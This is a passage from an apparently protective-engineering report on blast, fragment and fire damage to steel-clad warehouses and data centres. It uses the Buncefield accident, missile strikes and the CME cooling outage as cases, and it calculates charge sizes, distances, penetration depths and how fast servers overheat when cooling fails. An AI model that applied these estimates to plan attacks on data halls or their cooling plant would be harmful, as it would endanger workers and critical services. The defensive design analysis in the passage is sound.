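A pressure-impulse diagram plots these limits with impulse on the horizontal axis and peak pressure on the vertical axis. Each curve joins all the loads that cause the same damage. The curve is roughly L-shaped, with a vertical leg at i_min, a horizontal leg at p_min and a rounded corner between them. A load must exceed both minimums to cause that level of damage, so a very high pressure that is too brief will not cause it, nor will a long, weak push.

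Suppose a hypothetical wall weighs 15 kilograms per square metre, yields at 1.5 kPa after moving 5 centimetres, and fails at 30 centimetres. On a 6-metre rail, that failure point is a rotation of almost 6 degrees at each end. For this wall, i_min is about 110 kPa-milliseconds and p_min is about 1.4 kPa. If it is a side wall 50 metres from 50 kilograms of TNT, it receives a pressure of 10 kPa, seven times p_min, but an impulse of only 85 kPa-milliseconds, which is below i_min. The wall bends permanently by about 19 centimetres but doesn't fail. A load that rises to only 2 kPa, a fifth of the blast pressure, does break the wall if it builds up slowly, over half a second.

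This wall would take about 140 milliseconds to swing in and out once, while the blast lasts about 20 milliseconds. Thin cladding on long rails is therefore close to the hammer-blow case for most warheads at these distances, and a damage threshold based only on pressure can be badly misleading.

The model leaves out the air inside the building. A wall moving inward compresses the air behind it, which pushes back with a pressure equal to the air's density times the speed of sound times the wall's speed, or about 0.4 kPa for each metre per second. Atkinson uses this relation to explain why light walls slow down so quickly. The side wall above starts at nearly 6 metres per second, so the air resists it with more than 2 kPa, which is more than the strength of the steel. Including the air reduces the wall's bending from 19 centimetres to about 10. A wall facing the same explosion receives roughly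 twice the impulse and fails in the simple model, but with the air included it stops at about 25 centimetres, just inside its limit. This benefit depends on the building being closed, because air that leaks past the wall pushes back less.

Wesevich and colleagues found a similar gap with far more detailed tools. They loaded their building with a pressure of 4.8 kPa and an impulse of 138 kPa-milliseconds, doubled on the wall facing the explosion. The one-mass model predicted that most rails on that wall would rotate by more than 25 degrees, so nearly all of them would fail. In a simulation of the whole building, the largest rotation was 10.5 degrees, or 5.7 degrees when the simulation included the air inside. When they also replaced the standard load with a simulated vapour-cloud explosion, it fell to 3.4 degrees. The main frames suffered very little damage in every version.

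The direction of that result is convincing because the simple model ignores several real sources of strength, such as purlins that run continuously over the frames. The exact angles are less convincing because the study relied entirely on simulation, and it recommends field tests. The simulations also treated the joints between the rails and the frames as fully bonded, with no bolts or screws that could tear out, although in real buildings those joints often determine the outcome.

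### Published damage thresholds

Published figures for metal-clad buildings vary widely. *Explosive Blast*, a chapter of American guidance on protecting schools, has one of the fuller lists and refers readers to the federal manuals FEMA 426 and 427 for more detail. The table compares its figures with Atkinson's from vapour-cloud explosions and those from the simulation by Wesevich and colleagues, all converted to kPa.

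| Damage | Incident overpressure, kPa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage to cladding and roller shutters | below 0.5 | Atkinson |
| Large openings in a steel-clad wall | above 2 | Atkinson |
| Bent wall rails, frames almost undamaged | 4.8 | Wesevich and colleagues |
| Sheet metal panels buckle | 8–12 | *Explosive Blast* |
| Purlins and rails badly deformed, building beyond repair | about 16 | *Explosive Blast* |
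| Serious damage to steel-framed buildings | 28–48 | *Explosive Blast* |

Atkinson's figures show a warehouse wall opening up at 2 kPa, while *Explosive Blast* lists sheet metal as buckling only at four to six times that pressure. Both can be right, because Atkinson's blasts lasted for hundreds of milliseconds and so acted almost like a steady load. The main weakness of the list in *Explosive Blast* is that it gives no durations. It draws on three older works, including *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*.

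Nuclear tests are a poor guide to the damage from conventional warheads because nuclear blasts last much longer. At the same peak pressure, the blast from 20 kilotons lasts about 34 times as long as the blast from 500 kilograms. *Structural Damage from Air Blast* distinguishes nuclear explosions, whose long push and strong wind distort whole buildings, from conventional bombs, which do not normally do so. Applying a damage threshold from a nuclear test to a drone will usually overestimate the damage to flexible parts that respond slowly, such as rails and frames. The threshold may be about right for parts that respond within a few milliseconds, such as small panes of glass.

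Petrochemical companies have moved away from pressure thresholds for this reason. They commonly use criteria from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which grade each component by how far its ends rotate and how far it deforms beyond yield. Engineers therefore have to calculate the component's response before they can grade it. Combining these grades into one for the whole building is harder. *Damage Level Matrix and Damage Curves for Buildings in Refineries and Petrochemical Facilities* notes that ASCE's 2010 edition gave no specific method for doing so, and that the Army's method can greatly overstate damage to steel buildings with weak siding. Such a building can lose much of its siding while its frame is almost undamaged, and a single grade doesn't show this difference. ASCE has since extended its guidance to energy and industrial sites in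 *Design of Blast-Resistant Buildings in Energy and Industrial Facilities* (2025).

### Two warehouses at Buncefield

The best-documented damage to large modern sheds comes from an accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London. A petrol tank overflowed there on the windless morning of 11 December 2005, and a low cloud of vapour spread about 250 metres in every direction before it ignited. Atkinson (2017), in *Buncefield*, reports serious structural damage to buildings within about 100 metres of the cloud's edge. Lighter damage, typically to the cladding and weather seals of large commercial buildings, reached about a kilometre from the site.

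Atkinson's 2011 paper compares two warehouses with cladding of different strength. The first had strong cladding, assembled in layers on site. Along most of the front wall, the upright posts gave way before the sheets did, the rails tore from the frames, and large sections of wall swung inward in one piece, leaving about 30 per cent of the front open. Most of the cladding on the roof and side walls survived and did not need replacing. The second warehouse had weaker panels on steelwork that stayed largely intact. The panels bent inward all over the building before any large opening formed, so nearly all the cladding on the roof and side walls had to be replaced.

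Weak cladding therefore spared the frame, but the building lost all of its cladding. Strong cladding mostly stayed on, but the building lost its front wall as a result. Photographs of the cladding alone might give the wrong impression of which building was more badly damaged.

The rear walls of both warehouses failed outward. When the front opened, a pressure wave entered, ran the length of the nearly empty hall and rebounded from the far end. Atkinson's formula for a long, weak blast gives the pressure inside, P₂, from the pressure outside, P₁:

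P₂ = (C/2) × (√(1 + 4P₁/C) − 1)

C depends on the size of the opening and is about 10 kPa when 30 per cent of the wall is open. When the pressure outside is 4 kPa, about 3 kPa enters the building, so the roof and side walls bear a net inward pressure of 1 kPa. At the rear wall, reflection doubles the inside pressure to 6 kPa, and the net outward pressure of 2 kPa is enough to strip cladding. On the rear wall of the second warehouse, about half the supporting rails bent before the fixings failed. Elsewhere the fixings failed first, so the designer had matched their strengths quite closely.

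Small differences in strength decided which part of a wall failed. The first warehouse had extra rails at its corners to resist wind suction, and these limited the damage there because the rest of the wall opened first and relieved the pressure. A warehouse near a similar explosion at Jaipur in India had reinforced concrete walls, which held, but its roof failed. The roof came down to floor level on the side nearest the explosion and hardly failed at all on the far side, although the outside pressure differed by only about 20 per cent. Atkinson concludes that if the wall facing the explosion is strengthened, another face, typically the roof, will open. Data halls with precast concrete walls and a light roof resemble the Jaipur building more than the English ones.

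### How a vapour cloud differs from a warhead

A burning cloud releases its energy over a wide area and, at a distance, the pressure builds gradually. Investigators could explain the damage to concrete panels high on a building beside the Buncefield cloud only if the pressure had risen to between 15 and 30 kPa over several hundred milliseconds. A warhead's blast reaches its peak at once and has usually passed within 40 milliseconds. Because the pressure at Buncefield rose slowly, each warehouse had time to fail at its weakest point and the pressure inside had time to equalise with the pressure outside, so further increases outside did no more damage.

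A short blast can load several walls and roof bays in turn before air entering through an opening has had time to offset the pressure on them. The rear walls at Buncefield failed violently because a long blast wave entered through a large opening, so a single warhead exploding outside a long hall is less likely to cause that kind of failure. An explosion inside the hall, however, pushes every wall outward from the start.

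The accident also released much more energy than any strike by a single drone. *Process Plant Portable Buildings*, published by the American process-safety body CCPS, estimates the energy at about 8 tons of TNT from damage to buildings on the site. Standard blast curves give a pressure of just under 2 kPa at one kilometre for that charge, which is consistent with both the reach of the cladding damage and Atkinson's threshold. This agreement may be partly coincidence, because a single TNT figure cannot represent both the near and far effects of a vapour cloud explosion.

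The pressures near the cloud remain uncertain. In 2007 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* inferred no more than 20 kPa from damage to building structures, but well over 100 kPa from crushed cars and damaged trees. According to Atkinson's later paper, nearly all specialists accepted by 2017 that pressures exceeded 200 kPa throughout the cloud, but they still disagreed about how it had exploded. The warehouses farther out are more useful for comparison because the pressures there were lower and varied less from place to place.

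### The computers next door

The headquarters of Northgate Information Solutions, a software and payroll company, stood beside the depot. It was an office building with concrete wall panels, not a steel-clad shed, but it housed computers that other organisations depended on. The explosion and the fires it started in the building destroyed more than 200 production systems, according to Information Age's *Getting back to business after Buncefield*. The Independent reported that the company told the stock exchange its back-up systems were also inoperable. The explosion came at six in the morning, about an hour before a courier normally collected the night's client data.

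Digital Health reported that hospitals that used Northgate's services went back to paper. The company's disaster-recovery contractor started standby servers the same day, and Northgate restored all 212 of its internal systems by Christmas, two weeks later. It moved staff into an empty building it owned nearby. Northgate later said it had lost one tape's worth of its 40 terabytes of data, though a spokesman had earlier denied any permanent loss. Insurers agreed to pay £30 million for a new headquarters, according to Estates Gazette's *Northgate wins £30m payout for Buncefield oil explosion* (2006).

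No one has separated the computers that the blast broke from those that burned, so the case is weak evidence of how much pressure a server can survive. Copies of the data and spare machines elsewhere allowed the service to resume long before the building was restored. Even the lighter damage to neighbours was expensive. UK government figures list 92 businesses displaced for more than a week, 17 of them permanently, and local costs of more than £70 million.

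### When a collapse spreads

A portal frame that loses a column can no longer hold up its rafters. The roof on both sides loses support, so the immediate damage covers two bays, out to the next frames. The purlins determine whether the damage spreads further. They now have to span twice the distance, which quadruples the bending in them, and few purlins have that much spare strength. They sag and hang like cables between the neighbouring frames, pulling those frames towards the gap.

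The pull on each purlin is wL²/8s, where w is the load per metre, L the span, doubled by the loss of a rafter, and s the sag. For bays of 6 metres, purlins 1.5 metres apart, a roof of 15 kilograms per square metre and a sag of one metre, the pull is about 4 kilonewtons. The neighbouring frames can probably resist that, though the fallen rafter adds more. Adding 180 kilograms of concrete per square metre raises the pull to about 52 kilonewtons per purlin. Then either the connections tear and the collapse stops at the neighbouring frames, or they hold and those frames are dragged over. A heavy roof would be designed with stronger members than these purlins, but the designer would still have to choose between connections that tear and connections that hold.

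In a wide hall with internal columns, each of these columns carries roof on all sides, and in some layouts one column supports beams that carry several frames. Losing such a column removes support from all the roof that those beams carry. Designers limit the spread of collapse by tying members together strongly enough to bridge a gap, or by dividing the building so that one section can fall without pulling on the next. Expansion joints partly divide a large hall in this way where each side has its own columns.

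Such collapses seem to be uncommon in storms, which hit many more sheds than explosions do. The National Academies' *Damage to Metal Buildings* ranks types of wind damage by frequency, from failed overhead doors, the most common, to failed strut purlins, the least common. Strut purlins are roof members that brace the end of the building, and their failure brought down the whole end bay. The list also includes bracing that the contractor had left out and poorly anchored columns, so both design and construction quality affect the outcome.

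### Bombed factories and missile strikes

During the Second World War, British engineers studied how collapse spreads through a building. John Baker, who led much of the government's work on bomb-resistant structures, favoured steel frames that can bend a long way at the joints without breaking, because such a frame absorbs energy and may stay up after losing a member. Modern damage criteria based on rotation use the same idea.

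The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the war in Europe (1945) found that damage to factory buildings did not cause an equal loss of production. Raids in early 1944 damaged or destroyed three quarters of the buildings at plants making 90 per cent of Germany's aircraft, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. This was partly because the industry dispersed, which was possible only because much of the machinery could still be moved and used. A rack of servers probably could not survive a fallen roof as a heavy lathe can. Large formations carried out these raids, so the percentages cannot be converted into the damage from one bomb.

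Recent missile strikes on light steel buildings are a closer comparison for a single hall, but the records contain little detail. After Iran's ballistic missile attack on the Ain al-Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, commercial satellite pictures showed at least five damaged structures. Pictures of Israel's Nevatim air base in October 2024 showed a large hole in a hangar roof, with debris around it. If the roof around a hole is still standing, that suggests the collapse did not spread, but the frame may still be unsafe.

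Two Russian S-300 missiles hit the Nova Poshta parcel terminal at Korotych, near Kharkiv, on the evening of 21 October 2023. The S-300 is an air-defence missile that Russia has also used against ground targets. *Nova Poshta vows to rebuild after Russian missiles hit warehouse killing six* (bne IntelliNews, 2023) describes the company's security video, which shows people at work, then an explosion that blocks the view, then wreckage. The strike came within moments of the air-raid alarm, and the shelter was only 50 metres away. Six workers died that night, and the toll later rose to eight, according to Ukrinform's *Russian attack on Nova Poshta terminal*.

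RBC-Ukraine's *Attack on Nova Poshta terminal near Kharkiv* (2023) describes the terminal as almost completely destroyed, but the fire covered only about 300 square metres, which is small for a sorting terminal. If both are accurate, blast and fragments did most of the damage, and it extended well beyond the burned area. However, "destroyed" in a news report from the first night may mean that the frame collapsed, or that it was still standing but had lost its cladding and the sorting machines were ruined. The company's promise to rebuild and buy new equipment is consistent with either. Two missiles also leave two areas of damage, which may overlap.

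Without a fire, a single warhead is more likely to cause local than widespread damage to the frame, at least in a light building whose cladding fails early. Pressure falls steeply with distance, the cladding limits the force that reaches the steel, and in the simulated building the frames were barely damaged even where the rails bent badly. *Explosive Blast* also predicts that direct blast damage will be concentrated on the side facing the explosion. Local damage is a less certain outcome for heavy roofs, columns that carry large areas, and explosions inside the hall. The prediction does not apply to the cladding, which failed up to a kilometre away at Buncefield, or to the equipment inside the building.

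## Fragments, falling debris and the cooling plant

Fragments and falling debris can wreck servers in a hall whose frame is still standing. Undamaged servers can also shut down within minutes or even seconds if the cooling system stops removing their heat.

### How fragments form, slow down and pass through walls

When a warhead detonates, expanding hot gas splits its metal casing into fragments. Most weigh a few grams or less, but a few are much heavier. Their starting speed depends mainly on the mass of explosive per kilogram of casing. Small fragments slow down sooner in air because they have more surface area for their mass. Drag calculations suggest that a compact 10-gram steel fragment loses half its speed in roughly 40 to 50 metres, and a 1-gram fragment in about 20. The fragments also spread out, so a wall twice as far away receives about a quarter as many per square metre.

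An engineer cannot check a protective wall against every piece, so the usual method takes one design fragment, heavier than nearly all the others. *TM 5-855-1*, a US Army manual on protection against conventional weapons, sets out the calculation. The engineer puts in the fragment's mass and shape, its speed when it strikes, and the wall's material and thickness. The results are the depth of penetration, the speed the fragment keeps if it gets through and, for concrete, whether pieces break off the back of the wall. For a head-on hit on ordinary structural steel, the depth is

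X = 0.21 × W^0.33 × V^1.22

Here X is in inches, W is the fragment's weight in ounces and V is its speed in thousands of feet per second. A 10-gram fragment can pass through steel up to about 16 millimetres thick at 1,000 metres per second, and up to about 7 millimetres thick at half that speed.

Single-skin steel cladding weighs as much per square metre as a flat steel plate 0.9 to 1.5 millimetres thick. A simple energy balance suggests that the faster fragment would lose only about 1 per cent of its speed passing through it. An insulated panel would slow the fragment little more, because it has only two thin steel skins around a light core. The side of a server cabinet is also thin sheet metal.

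Concrete and masonry resist fragments much better, mostly because they are heavier. Penetration formulas for ordinary concrete give a depth of about 3 to 5 centimetres for the same fragment. The wall has to be thicker than that, because the back face can break away before the fragment reaches it. The table compares four walls. The masses of the last two come from ordinary material densities. The third column is an estimate for this one fragment and does not apply to a heavier piece or a warhead that explodes against the wall.

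| Wall | Mass, kg/m² | 10 g fragment at 1,000 m/s | Debris if the wall fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steel sheet | 7–12 | Passes through, barely slower | Light, sharp sheets |
| Insulated panel | 10–15 | Passes through both skins | Sheets and pieces of core |
| Solid brick, 100 mm | about 200 | Probably stops in the wall | Loose bricks |
| Precast concrete, 150 mm | about 360 | Stops in the wall | Flakes from the back, or whole panels |

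Hollow concrete blocks stop fragments less predictably than solid brick because a fragment may hit a thick web or only the two thin faces. Filling the hollows with grout removes most of that difference. An unreinforced masonry wall may stop the fragments but then fall on the equipment at a blast pressure of about 5 kPa, Atkinson's threshold for serious damage to a brick control room. Precast panels are strong but depend on the connections that hold them to the frame.

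A designer protecting equipment therefore has to consider fragments and bending together. The US Department of Defense's *UFC 3-340-02*, the source of the blast charts that many engineers use, has a separate protection category for equipment. Its 2014 revision reduced the rotation it allows at the supports of some reinforced concrete slabs and beams in that category. A wall that bends less is less likely to shed concrete on the machines behind it.

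Instead of building the whole hall this way, owners can shield a group of outdoor machines with a freestanding concrete or earth-filled barrier, or use a solid internal wall to keep fragments in one room from reaching the next. However, outdoor coolers need a large flow of air, so a barrier too close to them constantly reduces their cooling capacity.

### Falling debris, shock and dust

Overhead equipment can fall even if the roof stays up. A purlin that bends 20 or 30 centimetres pulls on every pipe, duct and cable tray hanging from it, which may snap a hanger or open a joint. Light ducts mostly dent cabinets and block aisles when they fall. A falling cable tray does more damage than its weight suggests because it drags on the connectors of several racks at once.

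Water pipes are much heavier. A steel pipe 300 millimetres in diameter weighs about 150 kilograms per metre when full, so a six-metre length weighs around 900 kilograms, two thirds of the weight of the equipment in Linwood's example rack. A falling pipe also releases its water. Earthquake bracing on pipes and trays should reduce this risk, though it is designed for slower shaking.

The roof's construction matters just as much. The sheets and purlins above one two-by-four-foot rack weigh about 11 kilograms, and a tornado-resistant concrete layer would add 130 kilograms. A slab falling from the roof of the hypothetical 12-metre-high hall would reach the top of the racks at about 13 metres per second. Steel sheets do less harm because they tend to hang from their remaining screws or flutter down. Rooftop cooling machines can weigh several tonnes each, but they endanger the racks below only if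 the roof beams or their supports fail.

Blast alone moves a full rack very little. At 50 metres, 50 kilograms of TNT produces an impulse of 85 kPa-milliseconds. Acting on the side of Linwood's rack in the open, that impulse would give the rack a speed of about 0.17 metres per second, compared with nearly 6 for the light side wall. Server makers commonly rate running machines for a shock of about six times gravity lasting 11 milliseconds, which changes a machine's speed by roughly 0.4 metres per second. By this crude comparison, the shock to the rack as a whole is within the servers' rating.

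The comparison leaves out that doors and side panels can hit the servers behind them, hoses and cables can pull loose, and a floor or wall can transmit a sharper jolt than the air does. Ratings also usually come from shock-table tests on single machines, whereas a liquid-cooled rack weighs over a tonne and has pressurised coolant and hundreds of connectors. Engineers have widely used damage thresholds for cladding but not for such racks, so any pressure given as the point where "the servers fail" is a guess.

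Dust can reach servers far from the explosion because fans pull it in. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common AI rack with 72 graphics processors, produces about 120 kilowatts of heat, about 97 of them in its chips, according to *On Chip Cooling for AI Data Centers using RackLevel Two Phase* (2026). If air removes the other 23 kilowatts and warms by 15 degrees, the rack draws in more than a cubic metre of air every second. A few minutes of drawing in dusty air can coat the inside with pulverised concrete, insulation fibres or soot. Dry mineral dust mainly blocks airflow, while metal particles or damp dust can cause short circuits.

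Newer racks may take in less dust because they need less air for cooling. Nvidia's earlier liquid-cooled servers had cold plates only on the main chips and used air for the rest, whereas Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a server cooled entirely by liquid. An owner would still want to shut down dusty machines and inspect them before restarting, and the inspection can take longer than repairing the roof.

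### Outdoor coolers, pumps and pipes

A liquid-cooled hall normally has two cooling loops. In the rack loop, pumps push treated coolant through cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips and have fine channels inside. The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes its heat to the outdoor loop without mixing the two fluids. The outdoor loop carries the heat to machines outside the hall or on its roof. An air-cooled hall has only the outdoor loop, and fans blow the room's air over coils that contain the loop's water.

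The outdoor machines are chillers, dry coolers or both. A chiller refrigerates water and can cool it below the outdoor air temperature, while a dry cooler only blows outdoor air over finned tubes. A puncture in either lets fluid escape, but valves on each side of the unit can isolate it while the others keep running. Engineers describe the spare capacity as N+1 or N+2, where N is the number of units the full load requires and the second number is the number of spares.

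If the outdoor machines lose power, they stop removing heat at once. Fans restart easily, but chillers need minutes and may not stay on. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) explains that in Sydney, the water returning to the chillers after a failure was sometimes too hot for them to restart. High pressure in the evaporators could shut them down again within minutes. Wild works for Cundall, an engineering consultancy that models such failures.

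Data halls that use warmer coolant depend less on chillers. Nvidia designs its new servers for coolant at 45°C, which dry coolers can supply in most weather, so chillers in a warm climate may run on only a few days a year. But a chip with warmer coolant starts closer to its temperature limit and reaches it sooner if the flow stops.

Pumps circulate the liquid in both loops, and they can stop without being damaged. A voltage drop of 10 to 15 per cent can trip a pump's electronic drive immediately, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. Servers keep running through such a drop on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that carries the load until the generators start. Chillers and pumps typically have no UPS, according to *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* by ASHRAE, the American engineering society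 that sets temperature guidelines for data centers. After a power cut, the servers may therefore keep producing heat on battery power while nothing removes it.

The rack loop's pumps need little backup power by comparison. Vertiv makes a backup unit of 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes for a cooling block that serves 4 megawatts of computing, or 2 to 3 per cent of the load. Most distribution units also have a spare pump. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017), by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, reports a test in which switching off one of two pumps left about 68 per cent of the flow. *Critical Cool Down*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes a similar test, in which engineers made one of a distribution unit's pumps malfunction and watched how the other responded.

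A broken pipe is harder to deal with than a stopped pump because the loop loses both fluid and pressure. The server maker Supermicro warns in *Multi-Agent AI Solution Using AMD ROCm* (2026) that a drop of only 1 to 2 pounds per square inch (7 to 14 kPa) can slow or damage hardware within seconds. The company was promoting software that finds and isolates leaks automatically, which it had tested in a simulation of 1,000 servers. The warning is plausible where pumps have little pressure to spare, but it does not apply to every loop.

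Closing the valves on either side of a break limits the water loss to the pipe between them, and a ring-shaped main lets water reach most of the hall from the other side. More valves and routes also mean more joints. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, an executive at the data center operator NTT says liquid cooling has more failure scenarios than air cooling for this reason.

### Distribution units and cold plates

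The distribution unit keeps the two fluids separate, so a leak in the outdoor loop does not drain the rack loop. Coolant still flows through the racks, but it can't pass its heat to the outdoor loop, so it warms until that loop recovers or the servers shut down. A leak on the rack side also leaves the outdoor loop intact, but the chips lose their coolant.

The size of a unit determines how many racks its failure affects. According to the Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers, small units sit inside a rack and serve only that rack, while larger ones serve one or more rows. A row-sized unit needs a spare that can take over its load. *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), from the data center company Equinix, describes the company's typical arrangement, with spare pumps inside each unit, two power connections and spare units in the building. Each rack's branch has temperature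 and flow sensors and a control valve.

A cut hose at the rack sprays coolant close to live electronics. The leak can damage the servers and the building, and the control system may shut equipment down to protect it (McGlocklin, 2026, *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*). McGlocklin, who develops cooling equipment at Schneider Electric, puts the price of a single AI rack at $3 million or more. The rack that Alkharabsheh and colleagues tested had couplings that seal when someone disconnects a hose. These couplings do not help if the hose tears in the middle, so the branch also needs a valve.

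Dirt can block the fine channels in a cold plate, and ASHRAE warns that they foul more easily than larger heat exchangers. If an explosion opens a loop to dust, the owner has to flush and filter the loop before restarting it, and may also have to replace cold plates that no fragment hit. Separate rack loops keep the dirt out of the rest of the hall.

Duplicating the coolant pipes all the way to every chip would reduce the risk further but is rarely practical, according to Davis (2025) in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*. Davis, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, argues that AI training can do without duplicate pipes because very large clusters regularly lose individual machines anyway. The training software saves its progress at checkpoints and continues from the last one. A bank or an exchange that serves customers by the second is less able to tolerate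 losing a rack, and neither it nor an AI developer can work around the loss of a whole hall without computers elsewhere.

### How quickly servers overheat

An air-cooled hall takes minutes to heat up after its cooling stops. The 144,000 cubic metres of air in the invented hall would absorb 10 megawatts for about three minutes before warming by 10 degrees. Metal and concrete lengthen that time by absorbing some of the heat, but hot air trapped near the racks shortens it for some servers. ASHRAE's figures are similar, with air-cooled halls usually having at least a minute without cooling, and often several, before servers had to slow down.

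Liquid-cooled servers have much less time, and the published figures disagree about how much less.

| Case | Time | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled server, time constant | 5–10 min | Calculation | ASHRAE |
| 160 W chip at full load, all pumps off | 23–34 s | Measurement, 2017 | Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Same chip at a quarter load | 56–82 s | Measurement, 2017 | Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
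| Same chip when idle | 305–353 s | Measurement, 2017 | Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Dense AI system after a cooling fault | seconds | Manufacturer, 2026 | McGlocklin |
| High-power chip after pumps lose power | under 1 s | Manufacturer, undated | Vertiv |

(A time constant is the time a temperature takes to cover about 63 per cent of its eventual change. The other figures give the time to a temperature limit or to throttling, which is when a chip slows itself down to make less heat.)

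The 2017 measurements are the most reliable, but the chips were weak by current standards. Alkharabsheh and colleagues ran a rack of 14 servers, switched off both pumps and recorded the chips' temperature and power. In each row, the shorter time is for coolant at 45°C and the longer is for coolant at 20°C. Computing load affected the times more than coolant temperature did. The chips leaked more current as they heated up, which raised their power by 6 to 7.5 per cent at full load until they throttled.

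A current GPU produces about 1,200 watts, 7.5 times as much as the 160-watt chip. With the same metal around it and the same temperature margin, it would throttle in 3 to 5 seconds. Larger chips have larger cold plates, so the real time may be longer. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models eight GPUs with their metal and water as a single mass that takes 12,000 joules to warm by one degree. Eight 1,200-watt GPUs would heat it by 0.8 degrees per second, so a 40-degree margin would last 50 seconds. This is optimistic because heat takes time to spread from the chip into the rest of the metal.

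*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate for a 5-kilowatt computing module in space, and finds that it would use up a 25-degree temperature margin in about a minute. It recommends cutting the power within a few seconds, because moving the work to other machines takes too long to protect the chips.

At the other extreme, Vertiv gives a figure of less than a second. Steve Madara, the company's vice-president for cooling, also says in Vertiv's *DCD AI Week* that the fluid in the rack loop cannot stop for more than a second. That may be true of a chip already near its limit if the flow stops instantly. However, pumps usually take some seconds to slow down, and Vertiv sells the equipment that would keep them running. Neither page describes a measurement to support these figures.

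When ASHRAE invited research proposals in late 2025, it reported that no figures had been published for how fast coolant may safely heat up after a failure in systems with high-power processors. It also noted that companies dislike admitting failures. The project was to start in April 2026 at the earliest and test the most powerful chips available. Until such test results are published, a few seconds to under a minute is a fair range for a full loss of flow at full load. A partial loss was much less severe in the older tests.

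Overheating stops servers much more often than it destroys them, because chips throttle and then switch off to protect themselves. Vertiv points out that memory, power regulators and storage may have weaker protection and that prolonged heat can damage them. Cutting the servers' power is therefore a sound last resort, though it ends any running jobs.

Stored cold water can keep absorbing heat for a while if the outdoor loop fails and the pumps still run. A tank of 43 cubic metres can absorb 10 megawatts for three minutes while its water warms by 10 degrees. ASME also describes designers oversizing pipes to hold more coolant. In Wild's model of one hall, temperatures exceeded ASHRAE's limits within seconds when the cooling system had neither stored water nor backup power. Battery power for pumps and fans delayed the rise, but storage helped most. The model matched temperatures in the thermal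 stores to within 0.2 degrees in a live power-cut test in October 2025. This is good evidence for its treatment of the tanks but weaker evidence for its predictions inside a server.

A tank of stored coolant does not help a rack whose own hose has failed. In ASHRAE's planned tests, some runs stop the outdoor pumps for 75, 150 and 225 seconds while the rack loop keeps running with one, two and three minutes of stored coolant, and separate runs stop the flow in the rack loop itself.

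### The outage that halted CME trading

Late on 27 November 2025, a cooling failure at an undamaged data center near Chicago halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. CME, the data center's most important customer, runs its markets from the building in Aurora, Illinois, which it sold to the data center company CyrusOne in 2016 and leased back. The exchange averaged over 26 million contracts a day in October, according to Fortune (2025).

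Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. CME said the first repair attempts made things worse and led several chillers to fail. CyrusOne said the building never lost power.

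A confidential analysis described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) dates the first problems to about 12 hours before the markets went down. CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 that morning. The case is good evidence of how long a hall can be out of action with its structure and power intact, but because the problems built up slowly, it does not show how fast racks heat up after a sudden loss of cooling. *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the temperature above 100°F (38°C), which is plausible but weakly sourced.

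Spare cooling units did not prevent the outage. *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the cooling in its headline as N+2, meaning two more units than the load required. That protects against two independent breakdowns, but not against one mistake that affects all the units or a repair that disables several. CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity, as Capital Brief's *CME outage continues to disrupt global futures trading* reported, and brought in extra equipment. By the Sunday it had added more backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

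CME also had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it, because early information suggested the interruption would be short. Deciding whether to switch sites is hardest in the first hour, when nobody knows how long the repair will take. An explosion might make the decision easier, since the damage is obvious.

An electrical fault can also stop a data centre's cooling, as happened at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research centre. A fault in an uninterruptible power supply shut down all the chillers and water pumps, the data centre overheated, and staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. They traced the fault to a blown inverter, which converts battery power into mains-type current, then connected the equipment directly to the grid and restarted the cooling and the computers. When the laboratory first reported the failure, it could not yet explain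 why the fault had stopped all the chillers and pumps.

### Separating the spares

Both failures affected machines that were meant to back each other up. An explosion can also disable adjacent spares together, because fragments from one warhead spread over a wide area. Spare units protect against breakdowns, but they protect against an explosion only if distance or a solid wall separates them. The same applies to shared pipe routes, power feeds, control cabinets, and generators with their fuel.

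Separate cooling loops for each hall, or for each part of a large hall, prevent one leak from draining the whole site. Valves between the loops can let one loop support another in an emergency, provided that they normally stay closed and that sensors or staff can quickly close them again. Each valve should default to a safe position when it loses power, which may be closed to isolate a leak or open to keep coolant flowing to undamaged racks.

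Separating cooling equipment costs more because it takes extra land and cable, and the longer pipes need stronger pumps and have more joints that can leak. A designer who cannot afford two fully separate plants can still get part of the benefit from barriers between groups of coolers, tanks close to the racks, and ready connections for hired chillers, which let a contractor begin restoring cooling before the original plant is repaired. The owner still has to clear the debris and any smoke residue or firefighting water before it is safe to switch the servers back on.

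## Fire after the hit

A small warhead can destroy a whole building if it starts a fire that nobody stops early. On 26 August 2026 drones struck a warehouse of the Russian online retailer Wildberries in Kotovsk, and the resulting fire covered more than 100,000 square metres, according to hromadske's *Drone attack sets massive Wildberries warehouse ablaze in Russia*. Three drones had reached the building. Even 50 kilograms of TNT in the open produces a blast overpressure of 10 kPa only out to about 50 metres, and three circles of that radius cover less than 24,000 square metres, so fire must account for most of the loss.

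### From the explosion to a spreading fire

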